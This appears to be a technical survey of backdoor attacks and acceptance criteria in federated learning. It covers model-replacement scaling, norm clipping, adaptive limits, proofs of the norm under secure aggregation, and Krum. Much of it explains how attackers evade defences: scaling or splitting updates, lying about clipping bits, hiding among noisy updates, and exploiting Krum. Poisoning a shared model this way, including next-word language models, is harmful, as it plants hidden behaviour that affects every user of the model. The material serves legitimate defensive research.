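# Acceptance criteria against backdoors in federated learning: several attackers, scaled updates and attacks before convergence

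## How a client can plant a backdoor, and what an acceptance threshold decides

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without them sharing that data. A central server holds the shared model, called the global model, and sends copies to clients, such as phones, hospitals, and other devices and organisations with their own data. Each client trains its copy on its data and returns the trained model. Its update is the difference between the model it returns and the one it received. The server combines the updates into a new global model and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method with phones in mind, since photos and typed messages make good training data and people have strong reasons not to upload them. Google, Apple and Meta have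 since built production systems on it, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

In federated learning, clients keep their training data private, so the server cannot directly check that a client trained as it should. An attacker who controls a client can therefore try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the global model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and act normally on all others. One defence is an acceptance criterion, a test that each update must pass before the server uses it. It is hard to find a test that most honest updates pass and backdoored updates fail.

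### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues call their algorithm federated averaging. At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients, the cohort, and sends them the current global model. Each client in the cohort makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting the model in small steps to reduce its errors. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each in proportion to its client's number of training examples. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives ten million or more clients as a realistic population for phones, with a cohort of perhaps 100 to 1,000.

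Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The average performed badly when the models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model. In federated averaging, every client in a round starts from the same global model, so the server can treat each update as a vector from that model and add the updates together. The attack below exploits this additivity.

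Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the round with equal weights for all clients. *FLAME* (2021), a later defence paper, notes that work on backdoors often does this. Equal weights also remove one opening for fraud, since a client could otherwise gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out. Let G be the current global model, n the total number of clients, m the size of the cohort, and u₁ to uₘ the updates. The next global model is

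G′ = G + (η/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

The global learning rate, η, sets how far the updates move the global model. If η equals n/m, the factor in front becomes 1/m and the server applies the plain average of the updates. A smaller η changes the model less.

Honest updates differ a good deal from one another, so an update's strangeness alone is weak evidence of an attack. One person's phone holds one person's photos and messages, and McMahan and colleagues define the setting partly by the fact that no single client's data represents the whole population. Datasets that differ in kind or class balance are called heterogeneous, or "non-IID" in the literature. Some clients also have far more data than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that, since federated learning is meant to benefit from unusual data, a server ought to accept even local models that have low accuracy and lie far from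 the global model.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the model classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted it to label green cars as birds but still recognise other cars. In another experiment, the model suggested the next word as a user typed, and the attacker wanted to choose the ending it suggested for sentences such as "pasta from Astoria is". These are semantic backdoors, which are activated by a feature, called the trigger, that already occurs in ordinary inputs, so nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use. Other backdoors have an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, that the attacker must add to each image.

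Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen label, counting only inputs whose true class is something else. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review and re-test of attacks by several clients at once, uses this definition of attack success rate. If inputs from the target class are counted, a failed attack can still score above zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues included them when they tested a pixel pattern meant to make the model label every image "bird", and a data-poisoning attack that had failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

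An attacker needs both numbers to be high. High clean accuracy also defeats the simplest defence, which is to test each new global model on some images. The server does not know the trigger, so it cannot add it to the test images, and without the trigger a backdoored model appears normal.

### Replacing the global model

Suppose the attacker controls one client, has trained a model X that does the ordinary task well and contains the backdoor, and sends X back as an ordinary update, X − G. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, 10 of them in each round, and η was 1. With these values in the formula, the attacker's update moves the global model one hundredth of the way towards X, while nine honest updates move it in other directions. Honest training in later rounds soon erases what remains of the backdoor, which is why poisoning the training data alone does so badly here.

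Bagdasaryan and colleagues asked what the attacker would have to send for the next global model to *be* X. Write a for the attacker's update and H for the sum of the other m − 1 updates, all of them honest. The round is then

G′ = G + (η/n) × (H + a)

Setting G′ equal to X and solving for a gives

a = (n/η) × (X − G) − H

The attacker cannot see H. Near convergence, though, it hardly needs to. Convergence is the stage at which the global model has learned most of what the clients have in common, and the honest updates, each pulling towards the peculiarities of one client's data, largely cancel. H is then close to zero, which leaves

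a ≈ (n/η) × (X − G)

So the attacker multiplies its update by about n/η. This step is called model scaling, and the whole attack is called model replacement. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker submitted a single malicious update, scaled by 100, in a single round. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the main task did not drop. Poisoned data without scaling had no effect in the same one-round test.

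Two features of the experiment favoured the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three held-out photographs, so the "almost 100%" success rate applies to a narrow range of inputs. They also gave no honest client images with the backdoor feature. They say the attack does not depend on this, but that the backdoor fades sooner when honest clients hold similar images. Sun and colleagues later let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, which seems a more natural assumption for something like a green car.

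The factor of 100 depends as much on the server's settings as on the attack. If the server had applied the plain average of its ten updates (η = 10), a factor of 10 would have been enough. The word-prediction experiment had 83,293 clients and an η of 800, which again gives a factor of roughly 100. Sun and colleagues used 30 clients per round and a server that applied the full average, so their attacker needed a factor of about 30. Comparing scaling factors from different papers is not very informative without knowing how far each server moves the model per round.

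Only the sum of the updates enters the formula, so the global model is the same whether one client sends the whole malicious update or several send parts of it. Five attackers in the same CIFAR-10 round could each scale by 20 where one would scale by 100. Bagdasaryan et al. and Sun et al. both split the scaling this way when several attackers are in the same round.

When the server samples clients at random without replacement, the number of malicious clients in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution. If an attacker controls 5 of 100 clients and the server draws 10, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious client, 34% contain one and 8% contain two or more. The compromised share, the fraction of all clients the attacker controls, stays at 5%, but the malicious share of a given round's updates may be zero or 20%. Experimenters sometimes put every malicious client into every round,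 a setting known as forced participation. Lian and colleagues found that many studies report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many took part in each round. This omission matters because, in their own image-classification runs, going from one malicious client to several with the same trigger raised the attack success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

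Scaling makes a malicious update easier to detect because it increases the update's norm, which is its length as a vector and measures how far it would move the model. Multiplying an update by 100 also multiplies its norm by 100. If X lies about as far from G as an ordinary client's model does, the malicious update will be about 100 times longer than the others, and a server that measures norms would easily detect it. An attacker can reduce this difference by looking for a backdoored model close to G, settling for a smaller factor and a partial replacement, or dividing the length among several clients. Each additional attacker in a round reduces the length that any one of them needs, so the problems of several attackers and scaled updates are linked.

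The last step of the derivation, dropping H, is safe only near convergence. If the attacker sends the scaled update anyway, the next global model is

G′ = X + (η/n) × H

which misses X by whatever the honest clients have jointly contributed. Early in training that is a lot. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that all clients are then teaching the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words and basic shapes, so their updates add up and overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor. An attacker cannot choose the round in which the server picks its client, which offers some comfort, but many federated models go on training after release, and a converged model that keeps accepting updates stays exposed for as long as it is in service.

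Sun and colleagues assume at this step that the model has converged far enough for each honest update to be short. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume only that the honest updates cancel out, so each may still be long. The global model ends up near X in both cases, but the server can spot the attack more easily in the first. There, a long malicious update is much more conspicuous than it would be among the long, scattered honest updates that heterogeneous data tends to produce.

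### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An acceptance criterion consists of a score and a fixed threshold. The server computes the score for each update and uses the update only if the score falls on the accepted side of the threshold. Sun and colleagues describe perhaps the simplest case, in which the score is the update's norm and the server ignores any update whose norm exceeds a limit M. Other scores measure an update's distance from the rest of the cohort, or its agreement with something the server trusts. Clipping is a related method in which the server shrinks an overlong update to the maximum norm and uses it instead of rejecting it.

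An acceptance criterion can reject an honest update, which is a false rejection, or accept a malicious one, which is a false acceptance. As long as the scores of honest and malicious updates overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

The two error rates are easy to misread, because attackers are usually rare. Take 1,000 updates of which 10 are malicious, and a rule that rejects 90% of malicious updates and 5% of honest ones. That sounds like a good rule. It rejects 9 of the 10 malicious updates and 5% of the 990 honest ones, which is between 49 and 50. So the server throws out about 58 updates, of which only 9 are malicious, and still lets one attacker in. In general, if p is the malicious share, d the proportion of malicious updates that the rule catches and f its false rejection rate, then the malicious fraction of all rejected updates is

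(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

which here comes to about 15%. For even half of the rejections to be correct, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. In a round without any attacker, and there may be many, every rejection is a mistake.

The same problem arose much earlier in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which stem from real intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 or lower for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. He worried that human operators would learn to ignore the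 alarms. A federated server applies its rule automatically, so its false alarms instead harm honest clients, whose data is left out of the model. If the rule looks for unusual updates, it is likely to reject the same clients repeatedly.

Published detection figures need care for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues define a defence's "true positive rate" as the share of the models it flags that are poisoned. Most statisticians call that precision and use "true positive rate" for the share of poisoned models that the defence flags. The rule in the example scores 15% on one definition and 90% on the other.

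Model replacement needs to succeed only once, so a rule that accepts one in ten malicious updates protects less than that rate suggests. If the rule's errors are independent from one update to the next, at least one of ten malicious updates gets past it about 65% of the time, and a lone attacker whom the server samples seven times has a better than even chance of passing at least once. The harm depends on the size of the accepted updates as well as their number. An update scaled by the full factor of n/η replaces the global model, but if ten attackers split that factor equally and the server accepts only one of their updates, the model moves a tenth of the way toward the attackers' model.

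The 90% figure also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to pass. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who knows the norm limit M and always stays within it. A norm threshold accepts every update from this attacker, a false acceptance rate of 100%, so the useful question becomes how much effect an update within the limit can have.

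### What the server can see

A server can score individual updates only if it can read them, and some systems prevent this because updates leak information about users. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a next-word model in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so an update reveals part of what the user wrote. Their remedy, secure aggregation, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

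In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9 and do all their arithmetic modulo 100, so that totals wrap round at 100. The first and second share the number 30, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 45. The first client sends 5 + 30 + 12 = 47. The second sends 7 − 30 + 45 = 22. The third sends 9 − 12 − 45 = −48, which wraps round to 52. The server can't learn anything about a client's value from the number that client sends, but the three numbers add up to 121, which wraps round to 21, the true sum of 5, 7 and 9. The full protocol does this for every parameter of the model and still works if up to a third of the clients drop out halfway. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data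 as it would without protection.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that secure aggregation helps attackers because it prevents the server from noticing an anomalous update or tracing it to a client. In 2018 they called anomaly detection inside the protocol a difficult open problem, but it has since become more tractable, at least for simple tests. *FLAME* included a way to run its defence under encryption. *Armadillo* (2025) is a secure aggregation protocol that works with input validation, in which clients prove that their hidden inputs obey some rule. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients commit to the norm of their update and prove that the norm is correct without disclosing the update.

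Secure aggregation is also far from universal. The computation and communication it requires grow quickly with the number of participants, and *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, puts the practical limit at hundreds of users per aggregation. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) report that Google has deployed two generations of the technique at scale, but that wider use has been limited because devices must stay online through several rounds of messages. Their new protocol needs only one message per device, though they built it to gather statistics, not to train models. Most of the criteria in the research literature assume that the server can read every update.

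Researchers disagree about how a server should handle client updates, and there are four broad views. The first is to limit the size of every update, so that no client can move the global model far. The second is to compare the clients' updates with each other and distrust those that differ from the rest. The third is to compare each update with a trusted reference, often a small clean dataset that the server holds. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) describes this approach as a popular family of defences. The fourth is that no threshold is enough by itself, so a server that uses one should combine it with other protections.

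## First view: limit how far any update can move the model

A server can apply the same norm limit to every update without identifying the malicious clients, and the limit restricts them whatever trigger the attacker chose. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) stress in *RoFL* that the protection still holds when the attacker knows the limit. Honest clients with unusual data lose little, because the server leaves an update of ordinary norm unchanged even if its direction is unusual. And since the server applies the limit to each update separately, a client can prove that it has complied without showing the server its update.

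### Clipping and rejecting

Write u for an update, ‖u‖ for its norm and M for the limit. Clipping replaces u with

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

When the norm is at most M, the divisor is 1 and the update is unchanged. If M is 3, an update of norm 6 is divided by 2, which halves its length but keeps its direction.

An attacker who knows M will keep every update within that length, so the attack does exactly as much damage whether the server rejects longer updates or clips them. For this reason, Sun and colleagues study only clipping.

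Rejecting long updates and clipping them to length M are equivalent only against an attacker who knows the limit. Rejection also stops a careless attacker completely, whereas clipping still lets in an update of length M. Clipping is clearly better for honest clients, because it only reduces the influence of a client whose data regularly produces long updates, while rejection would exclude that client from the model altogether. If the server expects attackers to know the limit, rejection loses honest data without giving more protection than clipping.

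### The largest shift in one round

Suppose the server averages m equally weighted updates, z of them malicious. Call the malicious ones a₁ to a_z. Their contribution to the average is (a₁ + … + a_z)/m. The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, and no length exceeds M, so

‖(a₁ + … + a_z)/m‖ ≤ zM/m

The attackers reach this maximum when all their updates have length M and point in the same direction. With M = 3 and m = 30, one attacker can shift the global model by at most 0.1 in a round, and twelve can shift it by at most 1.2. Without a limit on update length, the shift has no maximum, which makes model replacement possible.

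For a given M, the limit depends only on the malicious share z/m, so it is the same for one attacker among 30 clients as for ten among 300. If the server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n instead of 1/m, the limit is zMη/n. The formula does not hold if the server weights clients by dataset size.

The bound limits the length of the shift but not its direction, and a short shift may be enough for some backdoors. It also applies only to a single round. In the first example, an attacker who takes part in 100 rounds can shift the model by up to 10 in total. Honest updates may undo much of that shift, depending on what data the honest clients hold. Only experiments can determine how small M has to be.

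### Limits of 3, 5 and 10

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 3,383 users who had about 100 images each. The server drew 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens written by certain people as ones, while honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. One attacker took part in every round, which favours the attack.

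The attacker looked for a backdoored model close enough to the global model that its update, scaled by 30, would stay within the norm limit M. For limits of 3, 5 and 10, the model had to be within 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 of the global model, which are the values of zM/m for a single attacker. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

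This is good evidence that a limit can work without hurting honest clients, since even the successful limit lay above nearly all honest updates. But the margin can be narrow. A limit of 3 worked and a limit of 5 failed, and the norms of honest updates alone would not have shown that 3 was the better choice. The margin also depends on the backdoor. Under a limit of 10, the attack became harder as the number of people whose sevens it targeted rose from 10 to 50, because a small change to the model can't accommodate so many different handwritings.

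### Adding noise

Clipping is also the first step of differentially private training. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that the trained model would be much the same without any one person's data. After clipping the updates, the server adds random noise in proportion to M to hide what remains of each person's contribution. A real privacy guarantee usually takes a lot of noise. Sun and colleagues added much less, just enough to disturb a backdoor, and called the result weak differential privacy.

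They combined it with the limit of 5, which had failed by itself, and added Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise weakened the attack further and did not hurt overall performance much. They give its size as 0.025, described as the variance in the text but as the standard deviation in the plot. A plausible reason for the small loss in performance is that many honest clients repair the damage by teaching the main task again in every round, while only the attacker restores the backdoor. They admit that they have no method for choosing the noise or M. They used values that seemed reasonable from the privacy literature and left learning them to others.

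The values do not carry over well. Lian and colleagues tested clipping with noise against four attackers who shared a trigger, in a population of 100 clients with ten drawn per round. The attack success rate was 0.4% on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, but 66% on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, where the defence reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. The attackers did not scale their updates, so clipping may have removed little from each one, allowing the attack to succeed through repeated updates.

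### Ways to set the limit

A fixed M is the simplest choice, but no single value suits every model. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, note that update norms depend on the model, the amount of data on each device and the clients' learning rate, among other things. The fixed limits they thought worth trying ran from 0.22 to 0.95 on one of six standard tasks and from 16 to 135 on another. Honest updates also usually get shorter as the model converges, so a limit that was tight at the start later allows an attacker to send updates much longer than the honest ones.

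Lycklama and colleagues measured what happens when the limit is too loose or too tight. They trained a digit model with 30 clients per round and a CIFAR-10 model with 40, each with one attacker in every round. Limits of 10 for the digit model and 30 for the CIFAR-10 model were loose enough to let backdoors in. Limits of 0.1 and 1 slowed training because honest clients had to shorten their updates so much. Limits of 1 and 5 kept out a backdoor on common inputs with hardly any loss of accuracy.

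An adaptive limit follows the norms as they change. In the method of Andrew and colleagues, each client reports a single bit, which is 1 if its update was within the limit and 0 if it was too long. Let b be the fraction of ones and q the fraction that the server wants. The next limit is

M′ = M × exp(−0.2 × (b − q))

With q = 0.5, the limit M tracks the median norm. If 80% of updates are within the limit, the server multiplies M by exp(−0.06), lowering it by about 6%. If every update exceeds the limit, M grows by about 10% a round and reaches ten times its size in around 25 rounds. On five of the six tasks, clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight. The server needs only the sum of the bits, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

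This privacy study did not consider attackers, who could lie about their bit. If a share s of the cohort is malicious and always reports 0, the limit settles where (1 − s) × F = 0.5, where F is the fraction of honest updates within the limit. With 10% malicious clients, the limit rises from the median of the honest norms to the 56th percentile, and with 40% it rises to the 83rd. At 50% it rises until it covers every honest update, and above 50% it keeps rising indefinitely. Lying therefore helps attackers fairly little until they make up close to half of the cohort.

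Lycklama and colleagues also rely on the median, because a single attacker can distort an average as much as it likes but not a median. They set the limit M to 1.5 times the median of the norms that clients report. During training, this gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 for the digit model and between 1.96 and 2.81 for the CIFAR-10 model. These limits kept out backdoors on common inputs and did not slow convergence. The factor of 1.5 is one more value to tune, though they expect it to depend less on the model than a fixed limit does.

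Bagdasaryan and colleagues had refused to base the limit on the median because, they said, it greatly reduces accuracy. But the discussion they refer to is about replacing the average of the updates with a median. A word-prediction model trained that way reached 16.2% accuracy instead of 19.3%. Clipping at the median norm still averages the updates, and the later results suggest that it reduces accuracy much less.

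Clipping can have side effects, however. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example where clipping at a fixed percentile leaves an error that more training does not remove, and proposes changing the percentile over time. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports mixed results with adaptive clipping on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. It failed on the German next-word model, which made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. On the British English model, the estimated limit stabilized, and the developers could then fix it at 5. They recommend adaptive clipping mainly for finding a good fixed limit.

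Some recent defences filter the updates first and compute the limit from those that pass. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses their median norm as the limit, because its filter cannot detect updates that are abnormal only in length. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, take the average model of the accepted clients, add three standard deviations to each parameter and use the norm of the result. This is riskier than using the median, because one extreme update that passes the filter raises the average and the standard deviation, and therefore the limit.

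### The case against, and the reply

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping on their word-prediction task with 1,000 clients in a round. The attacker knew the clipping limit, because the server has to send it to every client, and scaled its updates to stay within it. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50 clients, or 5% of the round. Limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at predicting words.

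When updates were limited to a length of 15, five of the ten trigger sentences stopped working because their backdoors needed longer updates. Even between versions of a single sentence, the required length ranged from 26.7 to 89.5. A limit that stops one backdoor may therefore fail to stop another in the same model.

Defenders of norm limits can answer that 50 attackers in a round is a lot. If the server draws its 1,000 clients at random from ten million phones, and the attacker controls 1% of them, a round contains about ten malicious clients on average and practically never 50. To average 50, the attacker would need half a million phones. This reply is strong for phones but weak for small federations, because in a group of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round, one compromised hospital is already 5% of the clients.

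The loss of accuracy is also less general than the word-prediction result suggests. On image tasks, Sun and colleagues and Lycklama and colleagues both found limits that stopped an attack while barely reducing accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues examined why studies of norm limits had reached opposite conclusions, and they trace the difference to the inputs that the attacker targets. These can be common, such as ordinary sevens, or rare, such as sevens written in the European style or Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10.

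With M at 1.5 times the median, a single malicious update failed to plant either kind of backdoor. An attacker present in every round also failed on common inputs, with a success rate below 10% throughout training. On rare inputs it succeeded slowly, reaching 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients hold hardly any examples of rare inputs, so their updates do little to correct the model on them, and the attacker's small shifts add up. With a limit of at most 0.86 and 30 clients per round, one attacker can shift the digit model by no more than 0.03 in a round and about 2.2 in 75 rounds.

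Artificial triggers count as rare inputs. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to common images, an attack that had failed before began to work, probably because no honest client had images with that pattern. This is consistent with the high success rates Lian and colleagues found on two of their datasets, where the attackers also used pixel patterns.

Additional attackers weaken the protection roughly in line with zM/m. On common digits, Lycklama and colleagues found that the backdoor's accuracy was close to zero when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but above 50% when 26.7% were. At high shares, attackers who simply trained on poisoned data did nearly as well as those who scaled their updates.

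A well-chosen limit is effective against a sudden takeover by one or a few clients, but much less effective against a patient attacker with a rare trigger. Lycklama and colleagues think the patient attacker is unrealistic in large deployments, where random sampling makes it hard to take part round after round. They also doubt that any limit could stop such an attacker without preventing the model from learning rare but legitimate cases, because the backdoor and those cases both depend on the model's ability to memorise a few unusual examples.

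### Proving the norm of a hidden update

Under secure aggregation the server cannot measure or clip individual updates, so clients have to clip their own, and malicious clients would not do so. Sun and colleagues left this problem open in 2019. The RoFL system solves it by making each client prove that its hidden update is within the limit.

The client first commits to its update, parameter by parameter. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides a number, and the client cannot change the number afterwards. For a parameter w and a secret random number r, the main part of the commitment is

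c = gʷ × hʳ

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from c to w. If the server multiplies the commitments of all clients, the exponents add up, and it gets a commitment to the sum of the parameters. The secure aggregation protocol gives it the sum of the random numbers, which is all it needs to open this combined commitment and no other.

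Next, the client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement about the hidden numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. To show that ‖u‖ is less than M, the client also commits to the square of each parameter, and proves that the squares are correct and add up to less than M².

That alone would leave a loophole, because the arithmetic wraps round. Suppose M is 3 and all calculations are modulo 100. The square of a parameter of 10 is 100, which wraps round to 0 and passes as less than 9. The client must therefore also prove that each parameter is small. If a proof fails, the server discards the update.

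The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured 157 seconds of work on a fast client and 514 on a slow one. Each client had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

A faster version limits only the largest parameter instead of the norm. After the clients have sent their commitments, the server picks a random sample of parameters to check. If at least 0.5% of a malicious update's parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has only a one in a hundred million chance of missing them all. This cut the fast client's work from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling does not work for the norm, because one unchecked parameter is enough to exploit the wrap-round. Compressing the updates instead lowered accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 model from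 86% to 82%, and training still took ten times as long as with plain secure aggregation.

RoFL also has to abandon a round if a malicious client corrupts the masking. *Armadillo* removes this weakness and needs only three exchanges of messages per aggregation, compared with RoFL's six, however many clients take part. As long as malicious clients and dropouts each stay below a set share (5% in its tests), a malicious client can only submit a false update within the permitted range, which the formula zM/m already takes into account.

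*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) extends the proofs to other criteria. The proofs it describes cover the norm, the largest parameter and the angle between an update and a public reference, and all are tied directly to the encrypted update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* lets outsiders check that the server excluded the right updates, but its server reads every update and so gives up secure aggregation. The paper also explains why many other rules are hard to prove. Sorting numbers or finding a median takes many comparisons, and each must run without revealing anything about the numbers. A norm limit is easier to prove because it needs no comparisons between clients.

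### When clients add the noise themselves

Noise that weakens a backdoor can also hide the attacker. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published methods for detecting malicious updates in systems where each client adds privacy noise before sending its update, so that the server never receives a clean one. When attackers added the noise too, their backdoors became weaker, but the detectors could hardly distinguish these attackers from honest clients. The backdoors were strong when attackers left the noise out, but several detectors then caught the attackers.

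Li and colleagues then showed that attackers who coordinate can make each malicious update look like an honest noisy one while the backdoor survives in the sum. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack success rate averaged 90.3% across the six defences. The countermeasures they tried all reduced accuracy or privacy.

In FLAME, one of the six defences, the server clips the updates that pass its filter, but the attack success rate on MNIST was still 83% with two malicious clients in a round of 30. Noise from clients can also weaken a norm limit. If a client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters, the noise alone has a length of about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and an honest update of length 2 then has a length of about 10.2. The server has to raise M to at least that or shorten nearly every honest update. If it raises M, attackers who leave out the noise can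 use the whole limit for the backdoor, about five times what they would have had under a limit of 2. The server can avoid this by clipping the updates first and adding the noise to their average, but then the clients have to trust it to add the noise.

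## Second view: judge each update against the other clients' updates

A norm limit ignores direction, so an attacker can send an update of ordinary length that points wherever the backdoor requires. Comparing the clients' updates with each other can expose such an update. If most clients in a round are honest, the server can use their updates as a reference for honest training, without a clean dataset or any knowledge of the trigger. Like an adaptive norm limit, this reference changes with the honest updates during training.

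As with norms, the median of any score stays within the range of the honest scores if a majority of clients are honest. But this limits attackers less when the honest scores vary widely. If three honest clients score 2, 3 and 4, two attackers can push the median no higher than 4, but if the honest scores are 2, 3 and 40, they can push it to 40.

### Keeping the updates with the closest neighbours

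Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proposed a rule called Krum for distributed training in which some participants are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything at all because of a bug, skewed data or an attack. Let m be the number of updates in the round, as before, and f the number of malicious updates that the server wants to withstand. For each update uᵢ, the server finds the m − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

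s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the m − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

(Most papers write n for the number of updates, so the number of neighbours becomes n − f − 2.) The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. For an honest update, there are at least m − f − 1 other honest updates, enough to fill its list of neighbours. For a malicious update, there are at most f − 1 other malicious updates, so at least m − 2f − 1 of its neighbours must be honest, and it gets a low score only if it is close to them. The rule requires m to be at least 2f + 3, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes.

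In a small example, five clients have models with two parameters. With m = 5 and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest updates. The squared distance between A and B, for instance, is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| B | (5, 2) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| C | (4, 3) | 2 and 4 | 6 |
| D | (7, 3) | 5 and 9 | 14 |
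| E (malicious) | (−3, 4) | 50 and 58 | 108 |

Krum selects B. The average of the four honest updates is (5, 2.25), so B is a good choice, and better than the average of all five, which is (3.4, 2.6).

Krum discards four of the five updates, including three honest ones. Multi-Krum keeps more updates by averaging the q with the lowest scores. With q = 3, the server would average A, B and C and leave out D, an honest client whose data is a little unusual. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version of Multi-Krum with a slightly different list of neighbours.

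Whoever runs the server chooses f and q in advance, and neither rule has a cut-off score, so the server rejects the same number of updates in every round, whether or not an attacker is present. Choosing f means guessing how many attackers there are, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) treats the server's estimate and the true number as separate quantities. If Multi-Krum keeps m − f updates, the server accepts at least two malicious updates when f is two too low, however good the scores are, and rejects at least two honest ones when f is two too high.

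### When the attacker stays close to the global model

The main objection to Krum is that it can favour an attacker whose update is short. Near convergence, honest updates pull in different directions. Suppose the four honest updates are A (3, 0), B (0, 3), C (−3, 0) and D (0, −3), and the attacker sends E (1, 0). E is close to the global model at (0, 0), which is also the middle of the honest updates. Its two smallest squared distances to other updates are 4 and 10, which add up to a score of 14. The honest updates are farther from one another and score between 22 and 34. Krum selects E because it has the lowest score and discards the rest, so the attacker doesn't need to scale its update to keep honest updates from diluting it.

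*Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that Krum can select a very small malicious update when the honest ones are far enough apart. The original guarantee does not rule this out, because it holds only if the honest updates mostly agree. Let g be the update that honest clients would send on average and V the average squared distance of their updates from g. The guarantee requires that

2 × (m − f + (f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)) / (m − 2f − 2)) × V < ‖g‖²

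For five updates and one attacker, the factor in front of V is 18. Even the orderly updates in the table fail this condition if we estimate g and V from the four honest ones. V is then about 2.2, so the left side is about 39, while ‖g‖² is only 30. With 20 updates and four attackers, the factor rises to 91. In the second example, g is zero, so the condition cannot hold.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an early version of the Krum paper, suggests that participants reduce V by computing each update from more training examples. This reduces random noise but not the differences between clients' data, which are often the larger problem in federated learning.

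A later result bounds the damage without assuming agreement. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) considers a version of Krum with one more neighbour per update, and proves that the squared distance between the selected update and the honest average is at most

6 × (1 + f/(m − 2f)) × V

where V is now measured from the average of the honest updates. In the second example V is 9 and the bound is 72, so the selected update could lie about 8.5 from the honest average, although each honest update lies only 3 from it. The bound is correct, but it rules out very little when honest clients disagree.

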